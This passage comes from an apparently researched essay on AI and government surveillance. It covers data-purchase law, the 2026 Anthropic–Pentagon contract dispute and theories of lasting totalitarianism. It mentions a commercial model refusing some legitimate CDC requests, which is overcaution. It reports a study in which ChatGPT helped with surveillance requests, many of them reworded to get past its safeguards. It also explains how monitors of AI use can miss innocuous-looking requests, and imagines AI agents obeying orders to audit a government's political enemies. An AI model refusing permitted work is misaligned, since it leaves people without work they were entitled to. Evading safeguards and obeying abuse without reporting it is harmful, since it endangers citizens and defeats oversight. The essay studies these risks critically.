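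President Biden issued a separate memorandum on AI in national security in October 2024. The accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. No other federal rule probably came as close to banning a list of dissenters, but because of the word "solely", an official could have kept one by naming a second reason.

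The Trump administration rescinded both documents on 5 June 2026. Their replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, requires that AI be used in ways that respect civil liberties and privacy law, but leaves the details to a framework on governance and safeguards due in September 2026. Any protections in that framework could be rescinded the same way Biden's were, after less than two years.

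A statute would be harder to undo. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 to 199. It would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant or other court order to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill still before Congress, would limit purchases similarly. In 2025 Montana became the first state to ban its police from buying such data without court approval.

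The Biden White House opposed the 2024 bill on behalf of the agencies. It argued that foreign adversaries and private companies could go on buying the same data, so the bill would weaken American security without giving anyone more privacy. This argument leaves out what each buyer can do with the data. A Chinese spy who knows where Denise spends her Thursdays cannot arrest her or cancel her passport, but the American government can. The argument has also been weaker since April 2025, when a Justice Department rule took effect that bars or restricts sales of bulk sensitive data on Americans to buyers linked to China, Russia and four other countries.

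Another objection is that a warrant requirement would hinder the search for hackers. The NSA told Wyden that it uses purchased records of internet traffic to protect military networks and defence companies. A warrant requires evidence about a particular crime or target, and an analyst watching for an unknown hacker has neither. The same is true of a detective who hopes that phone locations will produce a suspect. For network defence, Congress could write an exception that allows analysts to look for attacks but not for people. An exception for the detective would be harder to justify, because the court in *Chatrie* treated finding an unknown person among everybody nearby as a search. A bill that required a warrant for such searches would make some crimes harder to solve, and its supporters should accept that.

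### European law

European police would find it harder to justify buying Denise's data. The EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement applies to personal data however the police obtain it. They need a legal basis and a specified purpose to process it, and they may process data that reveals political opinions only when strictly necessary. The directive also generally prohibits software from making decisions on its own that seriously affect someone, unless a law allows it and provides for human intervention. Police must log when and why someone consulted a record and, where possible, who did.

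In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that combining records the police already hold can intrude on privacy again, because it produces new knowledge about people. Lawmakers must therefore restrict which data the police use and which methods they apply, and set how serious a threat must be to justify the analysis. The case concerned laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg analyse their databases automatically, in Hesse with Palantir's software. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until that autumn to rewrite its own. Hesse did so and kept the software. American law has no comparable general rule on such analysis.

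In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice also struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep everyone's communications metadata. In 2020 it ruled that governments may still order such retention when they face a genuine and serious threat to national security, but only for a limited period and subject to independent review. This exception is large because the orders can be renewed. France has renewed its order repeatedly, so companies there have kept everyone's data for years under a power meant to be temporary. In 2022 the court ruled that automated screening of airline passengers must use criteria set in advance, which rules out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human review.

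The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned several uses of AI since February 2025. Police may not use profiling or personality traits alone to predict that somebody will commit a crime. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, or use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's political opinions. The ban on biometric inference does not cover a model that infers opinions from forum posts and purchases, which would probably be more accurate than one that uses biometric data. The police directive's requirement of strict necessity would still apply to such a model.

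These laws share a weakness because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when a private company runs them, and the police directive does not cover intelligence services. Hungary's domestic intelligence service could therefore use Webloc without breaking either law. EU data-protection law should still bind the companies that collect and sell the data, but enforcement is poor. In 2024 a data broker gave journalists at netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk 3.6 billion phone locations from Germany as a free sample.

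The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but required independent approval at the start and supervision throughout. It also required internal approval before analysts search with terms linked to an identifiable person. This requirement has the same gap as the American rules on querying, because a model can find someone without using such a term.

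The American reform bills would also leave most of the world unprotected, since their warrant requirement for searching Section 702 data would cover only people the law counts as American. The FBI might then need a judge's approval to find Denise's emails with her cousin in Lisbon by searching for Denise, but it could find the same emails without approval by searching for her cousin.

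## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance

American law largely allows government agencies to buy personal records and analyse them with AI. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep a limit on this practice in its contract with the Pentagon, and the government penalised the company. Two federal courts have judged the penalties very differently. The dispute is relevant to step 5 of the six-step argument because a company that refuses to supply a tool might restrain a government where the law does not.

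### From the contract to the label

The best account of the events is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

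That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

At a meeting on 24 February with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent because they treated the company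 as both dangerous and indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The talks with Anthropic continued. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice of the label, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The two sides never reached agreement, and in May the Pentagon announced AI deals with eight other companies.

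### What each side meant by mass surveillance

The Pentagon said that it had no wish to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and that the law already forbade it. If both sides had meant the same thing by "mass surveillance", Anthropic's restriction would have had almost no effect on the Pentagon. But Amodei was also worried about records that the government buys. According to Axios, he wrote that where such surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". The government does not count these purchases as surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would still allow an official to use a language model to analyze purchased records about everyone.

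OpenAI's first agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that limit to existing law. Axios reported that the agreement did not explicitly rule out analyzing bought data. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the text. The new version barred anyone from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and stated that the Pentagon understood this to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data it had bought.

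No court has interpreted any of these wordings. On their most natural reading, they would treat bought data roughly as follows:

| Use of bought data | Any lawful use | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's first wording | OpenAI's amended wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile every adult in California | Allowed, as agencies read the law | Barred | Unclear | Barred |
| Track one named American | Allowed, as agencies read the law | Probably allowed, since it is not mass surveillance | Probably allowed | Barred |
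| Look for a foreign spy and come across Americans | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, since nobody meant to track them |
| Profile everyone in Lisbon | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI's amended wording is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it covers domestic surveillance of any American and not only mass surveillance, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken it. Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to search purchased phone location data for a foreign spy's contacts in Fresno, and the agent returns a page on Denise Marsh, the invented bookkeeper, because her tenants' group meets in the same hall. The analyst could truthfully say that nobody had set out to track her.

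The amended wording also covers few of the agencies most likely to want such data. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in Windows on Theory that the company would not work with the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency for now, and that the contract had nothing to do with the FBI or ICE. All four agencies have bought personal data. Excluding the two intelligence agencies keeps OpenAI's models away from some of the most sensitive work, but it also leaves the wording untested at those agencies.

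### Two courts and two labels

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had applied the law on supply chain risks more broadly than it allows. The Pentagon had mainly argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped the argument.

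Lin also noted that the government had behaved oddly if it believed Anthropic was a saboteur. It had threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude, and had kept negotiating after applying the label. By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model, which the NSA had reportedly begun to use. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Guariglia (2026) pointed out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech.

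On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic after the company refused to allow the two uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not a supply chain risk as Congress defined it, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

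The two rulings disagree about the technology less than they seem to. Anthropic can't switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed, but the model can still refuse requests because of how the company trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A military planner has good reason to worry about such refusals, but deleting a sentence about surveillance from the contract would not have prevented them, because they come from training.

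On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order from March was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of military contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. Neither court has decided whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased records on millions of Americans.

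### Who should draw the line

The Pentagon has a case even if the law is imperfect. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted a role in operations beyond its usage terms, but a commander under missile attack should not have to call Anthropic for an exception.

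That objection is strong against Anthropic's limit on weapons but weak against its limit on surveillance, because profiling millions of people takes weeks of planning, which leaves plenty of time to ask a supplier or find another. The Pentagon could fairly reply that a vague ban makes officers hesitate over legitimate work, such as tracing a foreign hacker through internet records that include Americans. The two sides could have addressed that problem with a more exact definition.

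Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that an unelected company should not decide such questions for an elected government. He reasoned that if AI becomes as important to national power as Amodei expects, no government could let a private executive decide how to use it.

But Anthropic was deciding only what it would sell. Winning an election does not normally entitle a government to buy any product on its own terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Thompson's argument would be much stronger if only one company could provide the technology, because a refusal would then amount to a veto, but Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. An elected government also includes Congress, which has never voted to let the Pentagon analyse the whole population's records.

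Congress hasn't forbidden the government's use of bought data, which is the best objection to Anthropic's argument that the law has fallen behind. A company that restricts this use in its contracts imposes a rule similar to the House's 2024 bill on data purchases, which never became law. Anthropic could answer that the Senate never voted on the bill, and that a supplier doesn't need a statute to turn down work. Amodei also gave the Pentagon a more technical reason for the restriction, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that kind of risk, but this reason would weaken as the models improved.

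Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump White House's AI plan, thought the Pentagon was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms and cancel the contract, but not to try to cut the company off from its other customers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he also signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Unlike an ordinary cancellation, the label the appeals court upheld brands the company as a threat to national security. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the label mainly concerns the military's own contracts, so it is close to a cancellation. But after the announcements, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

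Ball's distinction is the most persuasive of these positions, but it settles only how the government may treat a company that refuses, not which uses of AI the government should give up. Steve Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well-intentioned, should be writing the rules on such uses. That leaves the task to Congress, which has not written those rules.

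### How much a supplier's refusal can achieve

A contract term works only if the supplier can detect violations, and Anthropic could not. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, and it could neither enforce them technically nor see what officials typed. Claude's military version gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If an official had used Claude to profile protesters, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

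Barak therefore puts more weight on safeguards that run alongside the model. OpenAI's agreement lets it build in such safeguards and place its own engineers with the Pentagon. He argues that the safeguards need not be perfect to stop mass surveillance, because such a large operation gives them many chances to detect it. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If a monitor catches only 1 per cent of improper requests, a single request will almost always get through, but the chance that a thousand requests all get through is about 1 in 23,000.

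This assumes the monitor has an independent chance of catching each request. If every request looks like an innocent summary of a forum thread, the monitor will miss them all for the same reason. The engineers may not know what an agency does with the summaries. And if OpenAI discovered abuse in a classified programme, it might be able to do little more than complain to the Pentagon or withdraw.

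A company can also train its model to refuse improper requests, but current models do this unreliably. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT with 110 surveillance-related requests between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. The other 55 were worded to get around its safeguards, and 40 of them succeeded. Some answers began with a refusal but then gave useful guidance.

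Hussain chose the requests to explore what the model would produce, and some could have come from an engineer with an ordinary job, so these figures do not show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. But they do suggest that critics of a government should not count on ChatGPT to refuse that government's requests. Refusals are also less useful against requests for software than against requests to read messages. An agency needs to obtain a working program only once, but to read a population's messages it would need a model to comply every day.

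Even a reliable refusal achieves little if a rival agrees. The Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI within hours of punishing Anthropic, and by May it had agreements with eight companies. Hegseth's January order applied to all the Pentagon's AI contracts, so those companies presumably accepted some form of the term Anthropic had rejected.

Open-weight models weaken a supplier's control further, because an agency can run them on its own computers without a company's permission and retrain them to stop refusing requests. Some Chinese police forces say they already use one, DeepSeek's R1, though they had no reluctant supplier to overcome. Open-weight models are often weaker than the best commercial ones, but sorting forum posts by political opinion does not require the best model. A boycott by every leading AI company would probably delay a determined government and lead it to make more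 mistakes.

Anthropic's refusal drew enough attention to bought data that OpenAI obtained explicit wording on it within days. The Pentagon thus accepted a limit much like the one it had punished Anthropic for demanding. One explanation is that OpenAI presented the limit as the Pentagon's own understanding of the law, which let officials say that no company had dictated to them. Another is Michael Horowitz's view that the dispute was mostly about personalities and politics.

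Anthropic's punishment may have a longer effect than its refusal. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the appeals court's decision stands, a smaller company with the same doubts about a surveillance contract would have good reason not to voice them.

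## Whether a surveillance state could become permanent

If suppliers, courts and voters all failed to prevent a total surveillance state, people might still get rid of it later. Step 6 of the six-step argument is that this would be hard. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years and East Germany only about 40, but if such states fell for reasons that technology can remove, how long they lasted is a poor guide to how long a future one would last.

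### How totalitarian states ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined those reasons in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). By a totalitarian state he means one that tries to remake its people, using an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Misery did not bring these states down. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war.
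2. The Soviet Union and China changed because of succession. New leaders, above all Mikhail Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping, would not keep paying the price in lives and wealth.
3. Senior officials lost faith in the system largely because freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and these officials were the likeliest to see such countries for themselves.
4. A regime can protect its officials' beliefs by cutting the country off, as North Korea has done. It then stagnates, and stronger neighbours may eventually be able to remove it.
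5. Technology could solve the succession problem by exposing disloyal candidates or keeping one leader alive. A world government would leave no freer neighbours.
6. A totalitarian state with these advantages could last for a very long time.

Succession matters because each new leader might dismantle the system. If each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that the system survives ten successions is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If the party could screen candidates well enough to cut the risk to 2 per cent each time, the system's chance of survival would rise to about 82 per cent.

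Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make much difference, which counts against step 6. After Stalin, Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to their rule came from "closet sceptics within the party", and a camera in every home would do little to expose them. He worried more about brain scans, genetic tests for political leanings, drugs that make people docile, and life extension.

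Language models weaken this objection somewhat. A party could have a model read 30 years of a candidate's messages, and Amodei's list of silent dissenters would be most useful to a regime if it covered the leadership. But ambitious officials are practiced at hiding their opinions, and some leaders change their minds after they take power. Caplan himself says that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear. Gorbachev may not have formed them by 1985, in which case even a perfect search that year would have found nothing. A machine that kept enforcing a dead leader's rules would be a more direct solution, if anyone could build one that later leaders could not retrain.

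There is little historical evidence. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case because the events were so closely connected. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists popular resistance, war and failed succession as ways a totalitarian regime can end, and the crowds of 1989 support including popular resistance.

In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan later suggested that revolutionary regimes mellow because careerists come to outnumber true believers after about two generations. This may explain why later leaders killed fewer people, but cautious careerists would have good reason to keep a surveillance system that protected them from rivals.

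Caplan's argument may also overstate what a surveillance state would need to become permanent. He notes that authoritarian states, which demand obedience but do not try to remake people, have lasted much better than totalitarian ones. Many are prosperous enough to let their citizens see the outside world without much risk. A total surveillance state needs only to watch and control its people. If it also made them reasonably rich, it might last without brain scans or a world government.

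Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decline, and at 25 per cent if only one remains. These figures imply that he saw at most a one-in-five chance of a single world state. He admits they are guesses, and step 6 requires far less than a world government that lasts a thousand years.

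### A tax agency staffed by AI

Stalin and Mao needed huge numbers of people to carry out their orders. On the blog Windows on Theory, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak asks what would happen if a government no longer needed them. He imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, and its leaders telling them to investigate the government's political enemies. Human staff might refuse or tell a journalist, but the agents might do neither. Barak thinks existing models could do much of the agency's work.

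Even a well-behaved AI agent might not notice anything wrong, because it would be given only one person's tax file and an instruction to audit it. A human auditor may recognise the name from reading the news at home. Barak points out that a language model has no life outside work, because each copy runs for only one task.

For this to remove the check of human refusal, several things would have to be true of the machines and the people around them:

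- The machines do nearly all the work, including hearing appeals and collecting the money. Otherwise somebody can still refuse.
- They obey improper orders, or can't recognise them.
- They don't alert anyone outside the agency, and its leaders control the records.
- The few people who train and instruct them stay loyal to the leaders.

Current models don't reliably meet the second condition, since they comply with some improper requests and refuse some proper ones. But a government could retrain an open-weight model to obey.

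The third condition is harder to meet than Barak's example suggests, because a pattern that no single agent can see may be obvious in the totals. Suppose the agency normally audits 0.4 per cent of taxpayers, but its leaders order audits of 1,000 of 10,000 opposition donors, candidates and journalists. Ordinary selection would pick about 40 of them. An inspector with access to the audit records would notice that the group was audited at 25 times the normal rate, and could use AI to look for such patterns. Barak agrees that AI can expand oversight as well as surveillance.

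Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, proposed on a Future of Life Institute podcast that AI systems be built to follow the law instead of a president's commands and to report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such systems could be more dependable than human staff, since every copy would report the same abuse. But leaders who planned to abuse their power would want to remove these safeguards, so a legislature would have to require them beforehand and let outsiders verify that they were still there, which no dictator would agree to.

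Human refusal has also been a weaker check on office work than on violence. The Stasi's staff opened letters for decades, and the man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years never heard a colleague ask whether a plan was lawful. Soldiers and police seem more likely to refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with machines would therefore remove the restraint that mattered most in Leipzig in 1989, whereas using AI in place of clerks would mainly reduce leaks. Amodei fears that armed drones would remove that restraint. A government has a monopoly on violence only as long as the police and the army obey, which weakens Barak's argument that this monopoly makes such machines unnecessary.

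### Surveillance as the price of survival

Caplan, Barak and Amodei all treat lasting total surveillance as a disaster, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that something close to it might be necessary for civilisation to survive. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. This happens to be physically impossible, but a future discovery, perhaps in biology, might let almost anyone cause mass destruction. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world.

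His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
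- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes a possible defence he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software would analyse the recordings and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. The cameras would also get around encryption, because they would record whatever people typed and read.

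Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of global output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. For today's population, that is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks technology may soon bring the price down to $140, but that figure is not an estimate of what the system would have cost in 2019.

He does not say anyone should build it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody can be confident it is false, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance. His argument supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. It also requires strong global governance, because a single country that refused to monitor its people could leave the others exposed.

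Instructions for a new weapon could spread within days, so the surveillance system would have to exist already, perhaps on standby. Bostrom accepts that this means preparing "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing the system to work only with permission from several independent parties and to show officials only what they need.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the premise in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the paper. According to a summary of the reply, he doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. Caplan had already argued that trying to prevent catastrophic risks could do more harm than the risks themselves. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he repeated that people who want a world government to deal with such risks could be preparing the way for totalitarianism.

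Caplan's objection is strong because a world could recover from many of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation, but perhaps not from a permanent tyranny. Accepting surveillance would make sense only if it reduced the risk of devastation by much more than it increased the risk of lasting totalitarianism. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but everyone who later controlled the system would also have to be careful.

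False alarms would also be a serious problem. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The hypothetical search for 3,000 American plotters produced nearly the same ratio, and acting on its results would have meant imprisoning about 330,000 innocent people.

Narrower measures would avoid much of this harm. Bostrom recommends starting with steps such as background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. He points out that these would protect against only some dangers. They are still the obvious place to start, because they apply to the people who handle dangerous materials instead of everybody.

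### Frightened officials and frightened citizens

Dictators often know little about their own position. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan thinks fear makes such mistakes more likely, because an official who warns of a disaster can sound disloyal. Ronald Wintrobe described a related problem, the "dictator's dilemma", in which repression makes the ruler less secure by hiding discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which enough repression leaves the opposition, as well as the ruler, unsure how popular the ruler is. That could partly protect the ruler, since people may hesitate to rebel if they think they are alone.

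Officials are one source of bad information. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that local officials hide incidents when their superiors demand stability, and exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance. Surveillance companies overstate how well their systems work. Officials also misuse the systems for their own ends. In 2022, for example, some officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

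AI could remove much of this distortion. In an interview for Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts said a government might no longer have to rely on people whose incentives differ from its own. A ruler whose software read the original records would not need a local official's summary. But engineers can be afraid of a dictator too, and might train the software to give reassuring answers.

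Citizens also withhold information, and replacing officials would not make them more candid. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A government that wants a model to recognise dissent has to train it on examples, but people who fear punishment provide few. More repression therefore leaves less useful information in the data. Yang tested this argument against quantitative data, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023).

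Roberts told Truex that the problem could be worst in a crisis, when the government most needs to control the conversation. People suddenly start saying things they had kept to themselves, and a censorship model that was not trained on such remarks may fail to block them.

Dictatorships can partly solve this problem by also training models on what people write in free countries. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, a 2023 article that Yang co-wrote, warns that data from democracies is valuable for AI used in repression. A model trained on millions of open complaints from abroad may recognise more cautious criticism at home. In Caplan's worst case, where one totalitarian government rules the world, there would be no free countries left to supply new data.

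A state can also learn from what people do. Someone who never criticises the government may still carry a phone to a meeting of its critics. Records of such behaviour are more useful for identifying organisers than for estimating how many people would join them, so the size of a crowd could still surprise a government.

### If AI replaces the subordinates too

Some of these limits on a ruler depend on officials being human, while others would remain even if AI did nearly all their work.

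| Limit on the ruler | If AI replaced most subordinates |
|---|---|
| Officials hide bad news | Mostly disappears, unless the system's builders hide it too |
| Officials refuse orders or leak | Disappears, unless the machines can refuse or report and the ruler cannot change that |
| Citizens hide their opinions | Remains, though records of behaviour and foreign data fill some of the gaps |
| Security chiefs seize power | Remains among the few who control the machines |
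| Freer countries survive | Remains, unless one dictatorship gains an unbeatable lead in AI |
| Citizens watch officials | Remains only where citizens have good AI and can use it safely |

Replacing officers with machines would leave fewer people who could plot against the ruler, but each of them could do more. Bostrom cites a report that during the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Control of an automated police force might change hands just as suddenly. A coup is a greater danger to the ruler than to the surveillance state, since the new ruler would inherit the system and might well keep it. But like any succession, a coup would also create a chance of reform.

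Rival countries would be a stronger safeguard if they stayed independent and free. Amodei fears that one country could gain a runaway lead, because each generation of AI can help build the next. In 2008 Caplan thought it highly implausible that a country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world.

Amodei argues that even if Caplan is right, several AI powers could each repress their own people. The number of free countries could also shrink without a war. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how China's tools of digital control are spreading abroad through technology partnerships and equipment sales. It also suggests that such tools may create the discontent they are meant to suppress.

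Citizens can use AI as well. Activists could have a model search thousands of government contracts for signs of corruption, or compare videos to identify a violent officer. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that new technology does not automatically favour either side. AI also makes text so easy to produce that a government trying to read everything would have much more to read, and Pan doesn't know whether monitoring would become easier or harder.

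But citizens under a dictatorship may not have the same tools. Roberts pointed out that China can block foreign models and control the domestic ones most people use. Pan once asked DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation when Mao came up. People with the right skills and equipment can run an open-weight model privately, but they would still lack the government's records.

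Citizens who film officials would also lack the state's power to punish. According to a commentary by Mike Magee, a legal observer in Portland, Maine, was filming an American immigration agent in early 2026 when the agent began filming her car and then her face. When she asked why, the agent replied that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Her recording could embarrass the agent or support a complaint, but only if a newspaper would publish it or a court would hear the case. If the government controlled both the press and the courts, filming officials might do little except identify the person filming.
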